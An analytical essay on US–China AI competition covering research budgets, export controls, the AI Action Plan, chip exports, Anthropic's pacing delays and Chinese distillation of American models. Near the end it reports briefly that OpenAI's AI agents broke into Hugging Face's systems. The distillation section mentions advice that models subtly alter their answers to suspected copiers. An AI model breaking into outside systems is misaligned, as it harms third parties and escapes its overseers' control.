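The proposed cuts would also affect the technologies in which the administration says it wants to beat its rivals. NSF's spending on AI, quantum science, biotechnology and advanced materials would all fall below 2025 levels. AI would fare better than most subjects, receiving $655 million, about a sixth of the agency's reduced budget. At NIST, funding for AI would rise by $17 million, while funding for quantum work would fall by $28 million and for biotechnology by $19 million. The White House also wants to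 close manufacturing centers that help small factories improve their production, something Kratsios says the country needs more of.

The cut to NIST's regular work is smaller than the figures suggest, because about $663 million of the reduction is for local projects that members of Congress had added to the 2026 budget as one-off items. Nothing similar explains the request for NSF. Donovan (2026) points out in *What’s Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?* that the administration has nonetheless proposed the largest federal research budget in history, but most of the money would go to the Pentagon's development and testing programmes.

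### How American and Chinese spending compare

In March 2026 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, reported that China and the United States each spend more than $1 trillion a year on research, with China ahead after adjusting for purchasing power (Wagner 2026, *China now outspends the US on scientific research*). The adjustment accounts for lower costs in China, such as scientists' salaries and new laboratories. At market exchange rates, the United States still spends far more. Agarwal notes in *U.S. Strengths in Science Persist, But China's Momentum Is Growing* that the National Science Board's 2026 *Indicators* report acknowledged the OECD finding.

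The two countries divide the money quite differently. These are approximate shares of all research and development in 2023, public and private, from NSF's statistics office and China's National Bureau of Statistics:

| Type of work | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 15% | 7% |
| Applied research | 18% | 11% |
| Development of products and processes | 67% | 82% |

The United States and China spend about the same in total on research and development, adjusted for purchasing power, but the United States spends roughly twice as much on basic research. This comparison can support either side of the American argument over what to fund. Someone who thinks China is winning because it concentrates on development will want the United States to do the same. In July 2026 Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, urged senators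 to shift money towards applied research and the industries that matter most to national power. Atkinson (2026) bases this advice largely on the challenge from China in *Measuring What Matters*. But those who see basic research as America's main remaining advantage will want to protect it, especially since China has been slowly raising the share of its spending that goes to basic research.

### The government as a shareholder

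President Trump asked Congress in March 2025 to abolish the CHIPS and Science Act. His administration instead turned some of the act's grants into shares. On 22 August 2025 Intel, the largest American chipmaker, agreed to sell the government a 9.9 percent stake, made up of 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, for a total of $8.9 billion.

The government paid for its Intel shares with money the company was already due to receive. About $5.7 billion was the unpaid part of a factory grant awarded by the Biden administration, and $3.2 billion came from a separate programme to make secure chips for the military. Intel's shares closed at $24.80 on the day of the deal, so the government got a discount of about 17 percent. But including the $2.2 billion in grants Intel had already received, the public had put in $11.1 billion, or nearly $26 a share, slightly above the market price.

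The legal basis for the government's stake in Intel is contestable. The act lets the Commerce Department award grants, loans and loan guarantees and enter into other kinds of agreement, but it includes nothing about buying a company's shares. The department obtained the stake by renegotiating, with Intel's consent, awards it had already made. Intel warned its investors that the deal might lead to lawsuits. The government took no seat on the board and promised to vote with the directors on most matters. It also received an option to buy another 5 percent, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority control of its factory business.

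Officials mainly argued that the deal would strengthen American chipmaking and that taxpayers deserved a return on money the previous administration had given away. The connection to China came mostly through Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan. Two weeks before the deal, President Trump had demanded that Tan resign over his past investments in Chinese companies. Tan went to the White House, kept his job and agreed to the stake.

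The argument about taxpayers explains the terms of the Intel deal better than the race with China does. Intel received no more money than it had been promised, and the government released it from most of the conditions on the factory grant, including the construction milestones. The stake gives taxpayers a share of any profits but does little to make Intel build factories faster.

The race with China explains another stake more convincingly, because the government put in new money to reduce a specific dependence on China. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California, and guaranteed it a minimum price for its main products. Manufacturers need rare earths for the magnets in motors and missiles. China dominates rare earth processing and had restricted exports three months earlier.

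### Is the old model of research failing?

Kratsios makes two arguments for changing how the government funds science. The first is that the "linear model", in which universities make discoveries and companies later turn them into products, no longer describes how discovery works. Engineering problems lead to new scientific questions as often as science leads to new engineering. The transistor and the transformer, the design behind modern language models, both came from company laboratories. American companies now spend around $700 billion a year on research and development, more than three times as much as government and universities combined.

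Kratsios also argues that the academic system has become less productive. Each billion dollars spent on pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, yields about one-eightieth as many new drugs as it did in 1950. Federally funded scientists spend almost half of their research time on paperwork. The average age at which medical researchers win their first major federal grant rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2008.

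Kratsios's second argument is that a government that only pays for basic research cannot trust that the benefits will stay at home, because other countries deliberately steer their industries. He calls this the "failure of the passive model". Americans pioneered lithium-ion batteries and flat-panel displays, for example, but Asian manufacturers captured the markets.

Only the argument about lost industries depends on foreign competition. Paperwork, aging grant winners and the mixing of science with engineering would justify reform just as well if China spent nothing on research. Kratsios admires reforms in several countries, including Norway and Britain, which are not competing for global dominance.

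In November 2026, Cole Donovan, a science policy analyst, replied to the case Kratsios had made in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for *The New York Times*. Donovan's first objection was that the government had never confined itself to basic research. When federal research spending peaked in the late 1960s, during the Apollo programme, most of it paid for development. Even now, about 74 percent of the research spending in the government's own laboratories goes to development, 16 percent to applied research and less than 10 percent to basic research. Many agencies do research for public purposes that have little to do with commerce, such as making maps or helping farmers through droughts.

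Donovan also doubts that science is slowing down, but he accepts the claim for the sake of argument and asks who would be responsible. Businesses and other private funders pay for about three-quarters of American research and development. Companies fund a third of basic research, up from 19 percent in 2000. If breakthroughs have become rarer as industry's role has grown, expanding that role further is not an obvious cure. Companies tend to fund early research close to their own business, in fields such as AI and quantum computing. They are much less likely to fund work like the research on the venom of a lizard, the Gila monster, that unexpectedly led to obesity drugs.

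This reply is a stronger argument against Kratsios's remedy than against his diagnosis. Most of industry's money goes to development, so the growth in that spending is little evidence of whether academic science has become less productive. The reply also doesn't refute Kratsios's complaints about slow grants and paperwork. But Donovan is right that the simple linear model was always a caricature, so its failure is a weak reason to move money away from universities.

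The two men disagree less about principle than they seem to. In the budget memorandum, Kratsios and Vought wrote that the government's comparative advantage lies in research whose benefits are distant and hard for a company to capture. Donovan would presumably agree. They differ mainly over how much the government should spend on such research and whether universities should keep receiving most of the money.

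### Applied work, chosen technologies or less research?

The turn toward particular technologies is the clearest change and the most widely supported. AI, quantum computing and semiconductors feature in both the 2022 act, which Democrats and some Republicans passed, and the missions that Kratsios and Vought set in 2026. The race framing may well have influenced this choice, since it directs attention to technologies in which one country could overtake another and offers little reason to study distant galaxies or the social sciences.

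The evidence for a turn toward applied work is more mixed. Chip subsidies, shares in companies and easier access to federal laboratories all favor industry. But the administration has told agencies to shift their research portfolios toward earlier-stage work, and that instruction should not be dismissed before agencies' 2028 budgets show whether they followed it. Critics don't believe the administration means it. Keivan Stassun, an astrophysicist and a dismissed member of the National Science Board, sees a push for faster commercialization that neglects basic research and the training of scientists. His comments appear in Li (2026), *美呼吁对“僵化”的科学体系进行重大改革*, a Chinese report on coverage in the journal *Science*.

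The White House has asked Congress to cut civilian research overall two years in a row, and Congress refused most of the cuts the first time. A race with China cannot easily explain these requests, which would cut quantum research and basic physics along with everything else. They seem to have more to do with the administration's desire for a smaller civilian government and its distrust of universities.

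Both parties nevertheless argued about the cuts in terms of competition with China, though they disagreed about the budget almost entirely along party lines. At the House hearing on 22 July, Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the science committee, warned that China's ruling party treats AI as a national priority and funds it accordingly, and his Republican colleagues praised Genesis as a way to stay ahead. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said that the administration was strengthening China's position while "decimating the US research enterprise", according to IANS's *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026).

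## The case for winning by deregulating, building and exporting

The administration's plan for beating China in AI relies mostly on private companies, with the government clearing obstacles at home and helping them sell abroad. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, is its best-known advocate. Other advocates include Michael Kratsios, who runs the office that led the writing of the *AI Action Plan*, and Sriram Krishnan, who worked on AI policy with Sacks at the White House. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, makes much the same case from the industry's side. They measure success largely by market share because, as the *AI Action Plan* puts it, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards". An ecosystem means the developers, customers and products that build on one another's work.

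The argument has four premises:

- AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, so a country gains mostly by using it widely.
- Markets and standards favor whoever spreads first.
- Regulation slows American companies more than Chinese ones.
- Selling abroad keeps other countries, including rivals, dependent on American technology.

The administration applies the premise about use to the American economy, where it sees "limited and slow adoption" of AI, especially in large organizations, as a problem (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, full text archived in AGORA). It wants industry to develop a "try-first" culture, and its main example of a sector that has been slow to adopt AI is healthcare.

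Nvidia is an example of how an early lead can last. Programmers have used its CUDA software to write for its chips since 2007, and a firm that switches to another maker's chips has to rewrite and retest much of its code. Huang says about half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese, and he would rather they kept writing for American hardware than for Huawei's.

Sacks warned in June 2026 that overregulation could make America lose a lead of six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Huang had gone further in November 2025, telling the *Financial Times* that China was going to win the race. He cited China's cheap energy and the spread of AI rules among American states, but softened the remark the same day.

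Supporters also hope that exports will spread American values. Stephan Lang, a former US ambassador for communications policy, told Roll Call that China treats networks as a tool for suppressing dissent, and that countries adopting American technology would get something closer to the American approach to privacy and the role of government.

Someone can accept one of these premises without the others. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century because it spread new machine-making skills throughout its economy, not because it dominated the newest industries. His argument supports the administration's concern with slow adoption at home, but it gives a government little reason to care whose chips a Malaysian data center uses.

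### What the AI Action Plan contains

The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025 after receiving more than 10,000 public comments. It contains over 90 federal actions under three pillars, namely innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, according to The White House's *White House Unveils America’s AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan itself neither changes the law nor provides money. Its force comes from three executive orders that President Trump signed the same day and from agencies' existing powers and budgets. These are the main measures with money or legal force behind them in House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), a hearing paper:

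| Pillar | Measure | Money or legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Automated laboratories that scientists can run remotely | Up to $100 million from NSF |
| Innovation | Open AI models for science | $75 million from NSF, $77 million from Nvidia |
| Innovation | Agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of truth-seeking and neutrality | Executive order |
| Infrastructure | Faster permits and financial support for large data centers | Executive order |
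| Diplomacy and security | Export packages of American AI | Executive order |

Under the innovation pillar, the administration also wants agencies to consider a state's AI rules before giving it AI-related funding, and to limit that funding if the rules could make the money less effective. It asked for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations and past orders so that the agency could drop or soften any that unduly burden AI companies.

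This pillar also includes measures that don't deregulate. The neutrality order, which has more to do with domestic politics than with China, puts a new condition on companies that sell to the government, although they can meet it partly by disclosing information such as test results. The administration also wrote that experts poorly understand the inner workings of advanced AI systems, and it called for research on how to interpret and control them.

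The infrastructure pillar covers chip factories, and the administration wanted to strip CHIPS Act grants of conditions it considered irrelevant. The third pillar includes exports to allies, but also stricter enforcement of chip export controls and new controls on the components of chipmaking machines.

### Faster permits for data centers

According to the law firm Mitchell Williams, the administration claimed in the plan that environmental permitting and other rules make it "almost impossible" to build AI infrastructure fast enough. The plan's main target is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before approving or funding them.

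The permitting order is meant to take data centers out of this process in two ways. Agencies must create new categorical exclusions, which exempt classes of project that normally do little environmental harm from detailed study. And when federal aid covers less than half of a project's cost, agencies should presume that the aid doesn't trigger a review, according to ESA's *President Trump Targets Accelerating Artificial Intelligence Deployment in Recent Executive Actions* (2025). A data center can qualify for help under the order if it needs more than 100 megawatts of power, about as much as a small city uses, or if its sponsor commits at least $500 million.

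The administration also wants more projects to use FAST-41, a federal programme that gives large projects a coordinated public timetable for their permits, according to Mondaq's *Summary of Trump Administration’s Release of AI Action Plan*. Agencies were to look for federal land suitable for data centers and power plants, and in July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. That October, the energy secretary asked the federal electricity regulator to make it easier for very large users to connect to the grid.

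There is little public evidence yet that these measures have sped up construction. NEPA usually doesn't apply to a private data center on private land with no federal money or permit, so the new exclusions don't affect many projects. Developers more often wait for a grid connection, gas turbines or local approval than for federal review. Supporters can fairly reply that federal reviews still delay some of the power lines and pipelines that data centers need.

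Local opposition may be harder to overcome. Dan Cassino, who runs the Fairleigh Dickinson University poll, told Roll Call that voters blame data centers for part of the rise in electricity prices. He thought the race with China might make data centers more acceptable to Republicans. But voters have mostly rejected the similar argument that national security justifies higher energy prices during the war in Iran.

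### How the exports programme works

The American AI Exports Program, which the government renamed the American SI Exports Program in 2026, is the most direct attempt to win the race for market share. The Commerce Department invites groups of companies, called consortia, to put together complete packages of AI technology that American diplomats and trade officials can offer to foreign buyers. International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the rules. Every package must cover five layers:

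1. chips, servers, cloud services and other hardware
2. systems for preparing and labeling data
3. AI models
4. security for the models and systems
5. applications for particular uses, such as healthcare or farming.

An American company must lead each consortium. American owners must normally hold at least 51 percent of the company behind the model, and no member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China.

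The department presumes that the hardware is American enough if at least 51 percent of its value comes from manufacturing in the United States. This test is a problem for American chip designers whose chips are made in Taiwan, but the department can approve a package that fails it. In exceptional cases, a foreign company (a "national champion" in the rules) may also supply the main hardware or the model for a package in its own country. The exception accommodates the many governments that want some control over their AI and won't buy everything from America.

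Applicants must identify the foreign competition in their target markets, but they don't need a buyer. A proposal is stronger if American help could lead a customer to choose American technology over that of a country of concern. If the department selects a package, its consortium may get introductions to foreign governments, faster review of export licences and referrals to federal lenders, but selection doesn't guarantee a licence, a loan or a sale.

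### Results to date

Companies submitted 78 applications to the US AI export program by the 30 June 2026 deadline. David Fogel, a Commerce Department official, said this was three times what the department had expected and called the contest "a race America has to win", according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials also complained that they had too few staff for the growing work of promoting American business abroad.

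On 16 November the department selected the first 33 consortia, about two months later than its timetable implied for a complete application. The 19 companies that lead them, some leading more than one, include Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake and Palo Alto Networks, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). A second route opened on 30 November for companies that already have a specific deal in mind. These companies can offer just the layers the customer wants, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026).

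The number of consortia measures the interest of sellers, not buyers. Large American technology companies already sell worldwide, so even a signed contract would not show that the programme had helped. Sam Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil raised this concern before the selections in *It’s Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026), urging the administration to use the programme as a tool of foreign policy instead of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. A fair test would be whether any customers who were leaning towards Chinese technology chose an American package because of the government's help.

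A deal with Qatar is a more concrete result. On 23 November the Commerce Department agreed to authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips, worth tens of billions of dollars, to the country through 2028. Qatar's national AI company may receive up to 100,000 of them, and American-operated data centers in Qatar may receive up to 200,000, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). The deal followed an economic agreement that President Trump made with Qatar in May 2025, so the exports programme is very unlikely to have produced it. The 300,000 figure is also the maximum that may be licensed, so actual sales could be lower.

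### Have safety rules cost American companies their lead?

There is very little evidence that safety rules have reduced the US lead over China in AI. When Sacks gave his warning in June 2026, no federal law required companies to test their AI models for safety before release. The state laws in California and New York mainly require the largest developers to report on safety. To support the claim, its supporters would need examples of models that companies delayed or research that they moved abroad, or evidence that the rules narrowed the gap with China, none of which an estimate of the lead provides.

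The leading companies don't seem to regard safety reports as a serious threat. In May 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic supported an Illinois bill that would require such reports, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*. Their support isn't conclusive. Large companies can handle paperwork that might burden a start-up, and they may have backed the bill mainly because similar laws in several big states would amount to one national standard. But if they had expected safety reports to make them lose their lead, they would have had good reason to oppose the bill.

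Chinese companies face rules too. Since 2023 they have had to put many public chatbots through a government security assessment and register them, and they must censor what their models say. These rules may slow research less than they slow consumer products, but they make it hard to argue that regulation burdens only the American side.

Sacks and his allies have a better argument about the future, which is that fifty states could pass conflicting laws and a small company might struggle to comply with them all. They can also point to Europe, where the European Parliament agreed in 2026 to weaken and delay its AI rules, partly to attract start-ups. But those rules can't be the main reason Europe is behind in AI, because it was behind long before they took effect. The risk of conflicting laws is a reason for a single national standard, whether strict or lenient, but not in itself a reason to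 have no safety rules.

Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, accepts that the competition with China is real but told Roll Call that people use the race to "unlock" policies such as overriding state laws and building infrastructure faster. He wants each policy judged on its merits. This seems right for data centers too, since slow permitting is a problem whether or not China is building quickly.

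### How long would an early lead last?

The argument about early spread is much stronger for chips than for models. A data center full of Nvidia hardware represents years of investment, and its owner has good reason to buy compatible equipment next time. Switching models is much easier, because many applications access a model over the internet and their developers can redirect requests to a competitor with modest code changes. In January 2025, DeepSeek's chatbot overtook ChatGPT on the free app chart of Apple's US App Store within days of the release of its R1 model.

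The administration hopes that American open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, will become global standards in some areas of business and research. They might, but Washington would still have little power over the people who use them, because a customer who has downloaded a model can keep using it without the company that made it.

### Does selling create dependence or help a competitor?

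Supporters of exporting AI chips say that if America won't sell to countries such as Qatar, Huawei will. This argument was weak in 2025, when the official in charge of US export controls told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would sell most or all of them in China. Supporters can reply that Huawei's output will grow and that customers who choose American chips now are likely to stay with them. That is a reason to sell early in contested markets, but the government could still refuse some sales.

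A sale to a friendly country can also help China if Chinese companies rent the chips over the internet. To address this risk, the administration issued new rules on 19 November 2026, three days after it selected the export consortia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted exports to foreign data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. The same rules formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world but never took effect in practice.

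The new restrictions are compatible with wanting the world to use American technology, but they show that the administration doesn't count every sale as a gain. The Qatar deal reflects the same caution. It restricts physical and remote access to the chips and requires checks on customers, and American operators would keep control of two-thirds of the chips.

The theory of dependence is hardest to defend for sales to China itself. Huang argues that these sales keep Chinese developers on American software and deprive Huawei of revenue it could spend on better chips. Both effects are plausible, but China set targets for making its own chips in 2015, seven years before the United States imposed broad controls on AI chips, so it would probably seek independence however much Nvidia sold there. Chinese companies would also benefit sooner than America, because they can use imported chips to train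 models within months. America gains from the dependence only if it can threaten to cut off supplies later, and cutting them off would not take back the models already trained.

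## The case for winning by denying China chips and technology

Supporters of denial agree that American chips are valuable and hard to replace, and they conclude that China shouldn't have them. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave the best-known statement of the policy in a September 2022 speech. He said earlier governments had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but the country now needed "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. A year earlier, the National Security Commission on AI had set the goal at a two-generation lead. Three weeks after the speech, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

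Denying China chips and technology has support in both parties. In April 2025 the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat at the time, Raja Krishnamoorthi, published a report accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of copying American models and evading export controls. They called for tighter controls. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also argued for tighter controls, alongside Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in President Trump's first term.

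Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most sweeping version of the case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and expected the government to eventually run the project that built it. He was less confident than Amodei that a lack of chips would hold China back. He thought China might make enough of its own and build power plants faster than America, so he worried more about spies stealing research secrets and finished models.

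### How a short lead could become a lasting one

The argument from decisive strategic advantage starts with when advanced AI will arrive. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei wrote that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) puts the arrival of "transformative" AI at about 2028.

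In this argument, whoever has such systems first may stay ahead, because AI that can do AI research helps to build its successors. If only the United States and its allies have the necessary chips, Amodei expects a "unipolar world", at least for a time, and he thinks they might be able to make a temporary lead last. If China has the chips too, he expects a "bipolar world" in which China might pull ahead, since it could direct more talent and money to military uses and has a larger industrial base.

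The step from a small advantage in AI models to military domination is the least secure in the argument. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how that advantage would produce domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. Amodei gives factories a large role in a world where the two sides have equal AI, so factories would presumably still matter somewhat if one side were ahead.

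The next claim is that compute is the bottleneck. In Amodei's illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent, and a $100 million model 60 percent. Researchers also keep finding cheaper ways to train models, and he guessed that the cost of a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year. But companies spend the savings on smarter models, so cheaper training doesn't reduce their demand for chips. This was his answer to people who thought DeepSeek's inexpensive models had made export controls pointless.

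Anthropic cites a study in which the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls. If the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls fourfold a year, a developer with one-eleventh of the compute would reach that level about 21 months later (log 11 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.7 years). This rough estimate falls within the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks is possible. It assumes that both sides know the same efficiency techniques and devote the same share of their compute to their best model.

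According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Yet Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, says that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Either the richer Chinese companies have much more compute than those two, or something other than compute is closing part of the gap.

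The last step in the argument is that the United States and its allies control the supply. Nvidia designs the leading chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes them, and South Korean and American companies make most of the fast memory they need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and it has never been allowed to sell one to China. An analysis cited by Anthropic estimated that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

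### A military case with fewer assumptions

Someone can support denial without believing that AGI is near. Biden's officials justified the 2022 rules mainly as a way to slow the modernization of China's armed forces, and the Select Committee writes more about theft, surveillance and weapons than about superhuman machines. This version needs fewer premises:

| Premise | Decisive advantage | Military version |
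|---|---|---|
| AI that surpasses people at most work may come within a few years | Needed | Not needed |
| A temporary lead may become a lasting one | Needed | Not needed |
| Advanced chips are the bottleneck | Needed | Needed for the most demanding uses |
| The United States and its allies can keep those chips from China | Needed | Needed in part, since higher costs and delays also help |

The military case for denying chips has its own weakness, because many weapons need little computing power. A drone can recognize a target with a small model on a cheap processor. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models. This supports the worry about military use, but a ban on chip sales doesn't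 stop anyone from collecting a model's outputs.

Someone who supports chip controls because they expect AGI by 2028 needs the controls to work for only a few years, but someone worried about the military balance needs them to work for decades, which gives China much longer to develop its own chips.

### Amodei's entente

Amodei proposed a larger strategy in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. An "entente" of democracies would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer to share the benefits of AI with any country that supported its strategy of promoting democracy, much as President Eisenhower offered civilian nuclear technology under "Atoms for Peace" in the 1950s. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would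 become isolated and eventually prefer sharing in the benefits to continuing a contest they couldn't win.

The entente strategy overlaps with the plan to win by exporting, and Anthropic supports the administration's AI exports programme. But the entente would use access to AI as something to bargain with. Amodei says he wants to prevent China from gaining military dominance, not to deny it the benefits of AI in science and medicine. That distinction would be hard to maintain, because a model that is good at designing drugs or finding flaws in software also has military uses.

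To accept the offer, Beijing would also have to believe that the coalition would keep its promises after winning. Bauschard asks how China would react to the prospect of overwhelming American superiority; it might take risks to prevent it. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that dangers on the scale Amodei describes need rules that reach beyond one coalition, and proposes a United Nations process to verify what countries are building.

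Amodei has since given China a larger role in his proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, he wants democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones on safety, as far as they can verify compliance. He would keep the export controls in the meantime.

### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Supporters of denial also present it as a safety policy. Anthropic argues that if Chinese companies are close behind, American ones will feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of losing. A comfortable lead would let both be more careful. Aschenbrenner made the same argument in 2024. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing down to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve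 alignment.

Two months later, Anthropic provided a small test by putting off training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay applies to pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the relevant paragraph of Amodei's essay. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

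In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Outside forecasters have estimated how much time each measure would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives results from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model, so its figures are not an independent check.

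| Measure | Estimated effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining delay of six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later | Gould and Bostock |
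| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later | Lifland |

The pretraining delay gains so little because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but even the longest wait in the table is far less than a year. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared the 14-day promise to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

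Apart from the days gained, six weeks of work on security could matter a good deal, since anyone who stole the weights would erase the lead at once. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just reached a natural break between models, and the announcement alone can't rule that out.

The episode partly supports the safety argument. A lead of 6 to 12 months over China left room for a six-week delay. But Amodei also wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic risked losing ground to OpenAI and Google well before any Chinese company could catch up. Keeping chips from China doesn't reduce that risk. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a problem in which each company might accept a slower pace if the others did too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his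 company had paused training in the summer, but only after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A country could also use its lead to go faster. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead "and the lead is growing". If American companies were using the lead to slow down, it would be shrinking. Anthropic argues that the lead gives democracies "breathing room" to write rules, and Amodei now wants a law that would let the government block dangerous training runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The benefit to safety therefore depends on legislation or an agreement among the companies, neither of which follows from having the lead.

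Lifland disagrees with Amodei mostly about how long safety work will take. He thinks it needs many years of slower development, far longer than any lead America has, and so probably requires an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. If China refused, he would fall back on a form of denial, trying to slow China down while developing AI as slowly as America could without losing.

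### The dispute over distillation

Supporters of denial usually say that Chinese models remain so close to American ones because of distillation. In the original technique, which researchers at Google described in 2015, a small model learns to match the full set of probabilities that a larger one assigns to possible answers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that American companies don't expose those probabilities to customers. A Chinese developer instead sends the American model many questions, collects and filters the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The best answers include worked reasoning, so the developer's model learns the method as well as the result.

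The practice has grown quickly. In testimony to the Select Committee titled *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026), an analyst at the America First Policy Institute, says that DeepSeek probably began with a few thousand samples. In February 2026, Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed more than 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax.

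In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six China-based companies of industrial-scale distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu). Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes resellers known as "transfer stations" that hide where requests come from. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, and that distillation was the "core" of these companies' development rather than a supplement. They advised American companies to share intelligence and to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect copying.

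The advisory carelessly gives dates that can't be right. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 for later versions.

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). They have a point, since American companies use it too, but the complaint is about false accounts and broken terms of service. The law on such conduct is unsettled, so Anthropic has asked Congress to clarify that these "distillation attacks" are illegal. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai interpreted an April 2026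 White House memo on distillation as part of a broader attempt to keep access to advanced AI in line with American interests.

Estimates of how much distillation has helped China vary widely. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Mahmood said the effect is hard to estimate, but he thought the steady lag of about seven months was a sign of copying, because independent research would be unlikely to produce such a regular lag. That inference is weak, because a developer with a constant fraction of its rival's compute would also trail by a roughly constant time if training costs fell at a steady rate.

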